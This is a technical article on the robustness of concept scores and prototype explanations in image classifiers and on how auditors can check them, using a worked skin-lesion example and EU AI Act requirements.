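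‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

Suppose an attacker adds a change δ of length r to the image. The activation then moves by at most Lr. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any fixed prototype p changes by no more than the activation moves:

| ‖φ(x + δ) − p‖ − ‖φ(x) − p‖ | ≤ ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ Lr

If L = 1 and r = 0.5, a prototype at a distance of 0.3 is at most 0.8 away after the attack, and one at 1.5 is at least 1.0 away, so they can't swap order. In general, the order can't change if the gap between the two original distances is greater than 2Lr.

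*Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, April 2026) applies this idea to classifiers that choose the class of the nearest prototype. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some of these classifiers already have provable guarantees. But these guarantees cover only distances in the space that contains the prototypes, and a deep network can turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in that space. Khalid and Paaßen prove that if the class stays the same for all activations within a distance ε, it also stays the same for all images within ε/L.

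The theorem guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation does. In the experiments, each class has only one prototype, so the nearest prototype can't change unless the class does. With ten prototypes per class, as in ProtoPNet, a different prototype of the same class could become the nearest without changing the prediction.

The inequality could also protect the location of a ProtoPNet match if it held for each patch activation. In the earlier head-and-belly example, the distances to the head prototype were 0.05 at the head and 1 at the belly, so the match would stay on the head as long as 2Lr was below 0.95. Neither paper on Lipschitz training makes this argument or tests match locations.

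The length r combines the changes to all pixels, so it differs from the usual perturbation budget. Changing each of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 color image by 8/255 gives a length of about 12.2. To guarantee that prototypes at distances of 0.3 and 1.5 stay in order after such a change, L would have to be below about 0.05. Shrinking all the activations and prototypes doesn't help, because it shrinks L and the gap between the distances by the same factor.

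In practice, training only encourages the network to stay within the limit. For each training image, Khalid and Paaßen add random noise and penalise the network if the activation moves too far. This takes much less computation than adversarial training, which has to search for a harmful change, but checking a few random directions can't establish that the limit holds in every direction.

The April paper set L to 1 and tested only single-step attacks on the predicted class. An extended version from November, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, used a limit of 0.032 and added PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The table shows its results for nearest-prototype classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten easy ImageNet classes). The last two columns describe the defended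 network.

| Dataset | Accuracy without an attack, ordinary → defended | Length of change needed to alter the class, ordinary → defended | Sampled pairs that break the limit | Average stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% → 98.1% | 1.57 → 2.93 | 25% | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% → 76.5% | 0.194 → 0.194 | 95% | 0.081 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% → 67.2% | 0.387 → 0.414 | 55% | 0.041 |

The defence works well against this attack on digits but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, the small gain is within the variation between runs, while accuracy falls by about nine points. Many sampled pairs break the limit on every dataset, so the theorem gives no guarantee at L = 0.032, and the paper calls the defence's robustness "empirical rather than certified". A stronger penalty reduces the violations but lowers accuracy further. At ten times the strength, 13% of the Imagenette pairs still break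 the limit, and accuracy falls to about 31%.

The results also show that testing with a weak attack can overstate how well a defence works. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.20 per pixel, the defended classifier keeps about 81% accuracy under a single-step attack but only 53% under PGD. This is still an improvement, since undefended models fall to almost zero under PGD.

The November paper also gives reasons to doubt the April results. It finds that a limit of about 0.7 or higher has almost no effect because ordinary training already satisfies it. The April paper used a limit of 1. The November paper also reports a mistake in preliminary experiments with L = 1, in which the attack optimised for a higher Lipschitz penalty as well as a higher classification error. This made the defence look much better than it was. The paper does not say whether the mistake affected the published April results,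 so those gains need to be retested.

Even in April, Khalid and Paaßen called the robustness "still not satisfactory for interpretability", because changes that people would ignore could still alter the predicted class. They also called for user studies to find out how much interpretability a deep network preserves.

### Steadier concept vectors

TCAV needs a different kind of defence, because an attacker can change its result without modifying the network. *Adversarial TCAV* (Soni, Shah and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to stabilise CAVs, published before Brown and Kvinge's attack on concept images. The title refers to a technique borrowed from adversarial attacks, which slightly alters each concept image and comparison input to strengthen the class that the network already predicts for it. This pushes the two groups of activations further apart. The method then fits several linear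 classifiers with different comparison samples and averages the resulting directions.

One test of the method used its concept activation vectors (CAVs) to retrieve images from 20 ImageNet classes, with 50 random draws of the comparison samples. With a CAV for fins in a VGG16 network, the average share of shark images retrieved rose from 18% to 77%. For cats' tails, the standard deviation between draws fell from 20.9 to 6.4 percentage points. The method therefore protects against an unlucky draw of comparison samples.

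A possible drawback is a change in what the CAV measures. Strengthening the predicted class of a picture of fins may make its activation more typical of sharks in general, and the CAV would then retrieve more sharks partly because it represents sharks rather than fins. Soni and colleagues did not check this.

They also report that their CAVs resist adversarial attacks, but they tested this by altering the classified images until the class changed, without altering the concept images. Averaging over comparison samples, like TCAV's repeated runs, would not remove a change that an attacker had made to every concept image or to the whole comparison collection.

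Computing the CAV from the difference of means instead of with a linear classifier would not remove such a change either, although *ConEx* cites a 2019 study by Martin and Weller as showing that CAVs computed this way are more robust to perturbations. Neither the combined CAV of He and colleagues nor the smoother α-TCAV score has been tested against an attack designed against it.

### Concept scores as detectors of altered images

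With the detector that Kim and colleagues suggested in the original TCAV paper, an analyst would record the usual distribution of scores for many concepts in each class and look more closely at any image with unusual scores.

Their only evidence was the small single-step experiment with false zebras. They did not measure how many altered images an alert would catch or how many genuine images it would flag, and they doubted that the idea was enough for a defence.

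Later work supports the premise but doesn't test the detector. It shows that attacks that change the predicted class also change the concepts inside a network. In *Unveiling the Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) broke these changes down into a set of directions and found that the directions responsible for an attack's success depend on the target class. For a given target, these directions were similar across attack methods and starting classes. A detector could look for them, but an attack that leaves the predicted class unchanged has no target class and may not produce them.

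The test by Soni and colleagues is also relevant to this idea. They expected altered images to move away from the CAV of their concept, and counted the fact that images stayed closer to their new CAVs as an advantage. This could be a disadvantage for a detector, which relies on altered images standing out.

False alarms could also be a problem. If each concept wrongly flags 1% of genuine images, and an analyst checks 20 independent concepts, about 18% of genuine images will trigger at least one alert. Stricter thresholds would lower this rate but miss more altered images.

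An attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it by adding a term to the PGD objective that keeps the concept scores within their usual range. No known study has tested the detector against such an attack. The detector also depends on intact concept images. If an attacker alters them before the analyst records the usual scores, the detector will compare new scores with a corrupted baseline.

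## What an audit can conclude from these explanations

An auditor might use concept scores and prototype matches to look for a shortcut, to show that a classifier ignores a protected trait such as sex, or to check one contested decision. They are most useful for finding shortcuts, because a misleading score does little harm if the auditor then tests the suspicion. They are weaker evidence that a classifier ignores a trait, because a developer who wants to hide the trait only has to keep it out of the explanation.

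When a person contests a decision, the case depends on the explanation of a single image. A TCAV score describes a whole class, so the auditor would have to rely on a prototype match or a list of predicted concepts. Researchers have altered both without changing the predicted class. Even a faithful explanation might not settle the dispute. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports the objection that an explanation can show how a model reached its output without showing that anyone should believe that output.

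TCAV scores only the concepts that someone thinks to supply, which also limits the search for shortcuts. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artifacts in training data to produce models that verifiably relied on them. They then tested whether concept activation and two other kinds of explanation would reveal an artifact that the user didn't know about, and concluded that these explanations may be ineffective for this purpose.

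### Who controls what

What an auditor can conclude depends on who controlled the inputs to the explanation. The last row of the table covers a developer who alters nothing but reports only the most favourable result.

| Point of attack | Who could use it | Can an independent auditor remove the opening? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept and comparison images | The developer, or anyone who can write to the image folders | Yes, by collecting new images and recomputing the scores | The new images may mix the concept with something else, such as a disease |
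| Classified image | Anyone who supplies or forwards the photograph and has a model on which to prepare the change | Only for photographs available from their original source | Someone may alter the next photograph |
| Training data | The developer or a data supplier | Partly, by inspecting the data and retraining | A hidden trigger that the auditor never tries |
| Stored prototypes | The developer, or anyone who can edit the model file | Yes, by comparing them with patches from the training images | The developer may supply false training images as well |
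| Other model weights | The developer, or anyone who can edit the model file | Partly, by testing the model's behaviour on altered images | The model in use may differ from the audited one |
| Choice of dataset, layer and method | The developer | Yes, by fixing these choices before seeing any results | The auditor's own choices also affect the score |

An auditor who collects new concept images could still be misled by altered weights, because a developer could try to train a network that uses a concept but has gradients that hide it from TCAV. To detect this, the auditor has to change the concept in real photographs and check whether the class score changes.

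Hidden triggers are harder to find because the auditor doesn't know what to change. In a concept bottleneck model, the trigger can be a combination of ordinary concepts. Sinha and Zhang describe an attack by Lai and colleagues that uses a fixed set of concept values to make the model predict a chosen class. Each concept in the set may look harmless when the auditor tests it alone.

### An audit of a skin-lesion classifier

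Suppose a developer sells a classifier that scores photographs of skin lesions for melanoma. Some photographs show a ruler beside the lesion. Rane and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma in ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin photographs, so a network could learn to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. The developer reports that TCAV found no influence of rulers, and provides the 50 ruler photographs used in the test.

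This may mean very little, as the following example shows. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers per image, and only the second affects the melanoma score, with a gradient of 1. The second number averages 2 for melanomas and 0 for benign lesions. A ruler adds 0.6 to it in a classifier that relies on rulers and nothing in one that ignores them. Melanomas make up 30% of the comparison images, so the second number averages 0.6 across those images. The table shows the average TCAV response for three sets of ruler photographs.

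| Ruler photographs | Classifier that relies on rulers | Classifier that ignores rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied by the developer, all benign | 0 | −0.6 |
| Collected by the auditor, 60% melanoma | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Collected by the auditor, 30% melanoma | +0.6 | 0 |

The developer's photographs hide the reliance on rulers without any change to their pixels. The ruler raises the second number by 0.6, but the lack of melanomas lowers it by the same amount. Over repeated runs with new comparison images, the response is positive about half the time, so the concept fails the usual significance test. With a more varied folder, a developer could get the same result by altering the pixels, as Brown and Kvinge did with striped textures.

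*SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy in machine learning, describes a similar problem in fairness audits. If the data are private and the model's owner chooses which samples the auditor sees, the owner can choose ones that hide the influence of a sensitive attribute.

When the auditor collects ruler photographs as they occur in clinics, the conclusion changes from "no influence" to "strong influence". This removes the developer's control, but the finding isn't yet sound. If doctors mostly use rulers for suspicious lesions, the auditor's folder contains many melanomas, and even the classifier that ignores rulers gets a positive response. Only the third folder, which has the same share of melanomas as the comparison images, distinguishes the two classifiers.

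The auditor can then test the finding without a CAV by adding a ruler to photographs that lack one and comparing the melanoma scores before and after. In the example, the score rises by 0.6 for the classifier that relies on rulers and stays the same for the other. Pasting in a plain strip of the same size would show how much of the change comes from the editing itself.

### Auditing several concepts together

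Matching folders by hand becomes impractical when many concepts overlap. In August 2026, Rane and colleagues published ICON decomposition, which analyses all the supplied concepts at once. It asks how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome, such as the diagnosis. For each layer, the shares add up to 1:

(sum of the concepts' shares) + (outcome's share) + (unexplained share) = 1

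ICON first uses partial least squares, a statistical method, to find the weighted mix of concepts and outcome that varies most closely with some direction in the activations. It removes that mix and direction from the data, looks for the next pair, and stops when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total association. ICON then divides the variation along each direction among the original concepts and the outcome, starting with the one with the largest weight. Each later one is assigned only the variation that earlier ones leave unexplained.

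Suppose the diagnosis alone explains 50% of the variation along one direction, rulers alone explain 20%, and both together explain 52%. A method that evaluates one concept at a time attributes 20% to rulers. If the diagnosis has the larger weight, ICON attributes 50% to the diagnosis and the remaining 2% to rulers.

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on 90 networks trained on artificial images, where they could calculate each concept's true importance. Of the 100 available concepts, 85 had no influence on the images. On an error scale from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement), ICON scored 0.34 and 0.22 in two hidden layers, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best competing methods. At the output, a standard regression measure scored 0.14, slightly better than ICON's 0.15.

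They also trained ten skin-lesion classifiers, adding an artificial microscope border to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma photographs. Across the ten networks, the border's share of the importance at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. In the network trained without the border, ICON assigned the border less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, even when the border and melanoma were strongly correlated in the audit images. A linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be predicted from a layer, assigned it up to 12%.

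These percentages leave out the unexplained share, which was about 80% or more in the hidden layers. A large unexplained share may mean that the list of concepts is incomplete or that the network encodes some of them nonlinearly, but the auditor can't tell from it which concept is missing.

ICON's way of dividing shared variation reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a real shortcut. If rulers appear almost only with melanomas in the audit images, ICON may attribute the effect of both to the diagnosis. The skin-lesion test of whether ICON detects real shortcuts used audit images with a border–melanoma correlation of only 0.30, so it doesn't show whether ICON would detect a shortcut when the correlation is much stronger. A developer who supplies the audit images could try to exploit this by choosing images in which the shortcut and the diagnosis almost always occur together, but none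 of the tests involved an attacker.

ICON needs a few hundred images labelled for every concept, and in the simulation its error levelled off at about 250 images. Such labels can be hard to get, and Delzer and Bender point out that the labels needed to correct shortcuts are rarely available. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with targeted tests, because the method observes the network without intervening in it.

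### Explanations between parties with opposing interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations computed after a decision can't do what the law seems to expect of them. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank has no reason to choose an explanation that helps the customer. A skin-lesion classifier can belong to both settings if its developer works with doctors to improve it and later has to convince a regulator that it is safe.

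Their argument rests more on ambiguity than on tampering. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so different methods can give different but defensible explanations. The provider can choose the method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data, and keep the combination that suits it best.

The demonstrations used tables of personal and medical data. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP, a method that scores each input's contribution, could explain the models differently even when they agreed on a case. On a credit dataset, each person had more than 100 possible explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". In a constructed example, changing only the reference data moved almost all the importance from one input to another.

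Most of Bordt and colleagues' argument also applies to TCAV, although they didn't test TCAV or prototypes. The comparison images serve as the reference data, and the analyst also chooses the layer and how to compute the CAV. Bordt and colleagues expected inherently interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but said they knew of no research on such models in adversarial settings. The attacks on ProtoPNets and concept bottleneck models show that this expectation was too optimistic.

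They add that checking an explanation requires at least the ability to query the system. An examiner with that access can ignore the explanation and test the decisions for discrimination directly. This argument is convincing for a loan application, where age and income are separate entries that the examiner can change. A photograph has no entry for "ruler" or "skin tone", so the examiner first has to decide what to vary and how. Concept scores can help the examiner choose what to vary, as long as the examiner then tests those choices.

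The main reply is that auditors should get more access. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that access to weights, activations and gradients allows stronger attacks and more thorough interpretation than queries do. They also argue that access to data and documentation lets auditors examine how the developer built the system. With this access, an auditor can recompute every CAV with new images and compare every prototype with the training data.

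There is good evidence that explanations can mislead auditors who can only query a model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) prove limits on how many queries an auditor needs to check explanations of individual decisions for consistency. Each explanation applies only to a small region around one input, and with data as complex as images, an auditor may rarely have enough inputs in the same region. They conclude that users who receive only predictions and explanations may be unable to tell whether the explanations are made up. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) likewise reports that an unfair model can be given fair-looking explanations as long as the auditor relies on them instead of inspecting the model.

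However, full access doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a decision to change. Even auditors who knew the whole procedure had trouble detecting when favourable explanations had been selected, because ordinary variation between valid explanations was often larger than the effect of the selection. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an examiner would have the resources to retrain a system that a large team had built.

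So an auditor with access can make the choices instead of the developer, but can't show which explanation is correct. The auditor can still measure whether adding a ruler raises the melanoma score, because that is a fact about the classifier's behaviour and doesn't depend on which explanation is best.

Queries remain useful even when the auditor has the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends query access as the minimum because query results reflect how the system behaves in practice. It also warns that overly broad access can expose trade secrets or help attackers. An auditor with both the weights and query access can send the same photographs to the supplied model and the system in use, and check whether the outputs agree.

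### Legal requirements and known cases

EU law requires some kinds of explanation but doesn't prescribe how to produce them. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). This duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments now in force, moved the start date for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The date for AI built into regulated products is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

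Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them (European Commission, *Article 86*). The organisation that made the decision must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers only high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as employment and education. A skin-lesion classifier sold as a medical device would probably count as high-risk under the Act's product rules instead, in which case Article 86 wouldn't cover it.

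The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, separately requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. As Bordt and colleagues note, it explicitly mentions an explanation only in a recital, which isn't binding in the way the articles are.

Neither Article 13 nor Article 86 of the EU AI Act specifies an explanation method or a test of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A developer could present a TCAV score or a prototype match in its documentation, but neither article makes these results proof of anything. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI) questions whether after-the-fact explanations are secure and reliable enough for official assessments. It addresses this warning partly to the experts working out how to apply the AI Act.

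There is no known documented case of someone manipulating a concept score or a prototype match in a deployed system. The attacks come from researchers' experiments. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such manipulation is rare, because few people check these explanations, and a developer who merely selects favourable images leaves no altered files.

### Practical checks

The auditor should choose the concepts, the layers, the method of computing the CAV and the threshold for a finding before seeing any scores. This prevents the auditor from searching for a preferred result and the developer from suggesting a convenient layer afterwards.

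For TCAV, the auditor needs several independent folders of concept images and many comparison sets. The folders should match the comparison images in diagnosis, camera and clinic as closely as possible. If five folders collected by the auditor give average responses between 0.5 and 0.7 and the developer's folder gives 0, the gap is much larger than the ordinary variation between folders. It needs an explanation, but the cause may be careless selection rather than an attack.

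The auditor can also use a noise baseline, adding random noise to the concept images or the classified photograph and recomputing the explanation. If noise changes the result as much as the suspected manipulation did, the difference is poor evidence of tampering. An auditor who has the model's weights should also run PGD, which is a harder test than noise.

With a ProtoPNet, the auditor can repeat prototype projection. If the developer projected the prototypes honestly, the distance from each one to its nearest training patch should be zero apart from rounding. A bird prototype taken from a car would usually fail this test. The prototype could pass if the developer also added cars to the supplied training images, so the auditor should look at the full photograph behind each patch. The test doesn't work for PIP-Net, which has no projection step.

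For a concept bottleneck model, the auditor can cover the part of the image that a concept refers to. Sinha and Zhang report that Raman and colleagues did this and the models still gave values for completely hidden concepts. If the score for "hooked beak" stays the same when the beak is covered, the score doesn't come from the beak in that photograph. Covering an equally large area elsewhere shows whether the network is merely reacting to the patch.

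Some concepts, such as sex in a brain scan, can't be pasted in or covered up. When ICON pointed to sex as a shortcut in a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans, Rane and colleagues trained a new network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of the apparent ability to detect binge drinking had depended on the difference between the sexes.

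### Showing that a concept matters, or that it doesn't

To show that a concept matters, an auditor needs a reproducible case in which changing the concept, and as little else as possible, changes the output. If adding a ruler raises the melanoma score in repeated tests and adding a plain strip doesn't, the classifier responds to rulers. The auditor doesn't need to find the best layer or CAV, and a low TCAV score from the developer wouldn't refute the result.

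Showing that a concept doesn't matter is harder. A TCAV score can be near neutral because the images are unsuitable, because the layer encodes the concept nonlinearly, or because positive responses to some photographs offset negative responses to others. The classifier may also use a stand-in for the concept. For example, a network that doesn't respond to a patient's recorded sex could still use body features that differ between the sexes.

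A second test can also overturn a negative result. Rane and colleagues studied a network that estimates age from brain scans, and checked whether it relied on other concepts as substitutes for age. They compared its errors on two groups of people with the same age distribution, one of which they selected so that the concept no longer varied with age. For the six concepts they could test this way, the errors didn't differ significantly. But a more sensitive statistical test showed that the predictions depended slightly on two of the six, reaction time and frequency of alcohol use, so it would have been wrong to report that the network ignored them.

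An auditor can report an upper limit on how often an added feature changes the diagnosis, and the conditions of the test. If adding a ruler changes the diagnosis in none of 300 randomly chosen photographs, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to rulers of the kind tested and photographs from the same source. In a clinic with 100,000 patients a year, up to about 1,000 diagnoses could still change.

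The developer's interests affect how much weight a score deserves. A developer's report that its classifier relies on rulers is fairly credible because it harms the developer's case. An auditor should repeat the test with independently collected images before accepting a report that helps the developer, such as one that the classifier ignores rulers or relies on the irregular borders doctors look for.
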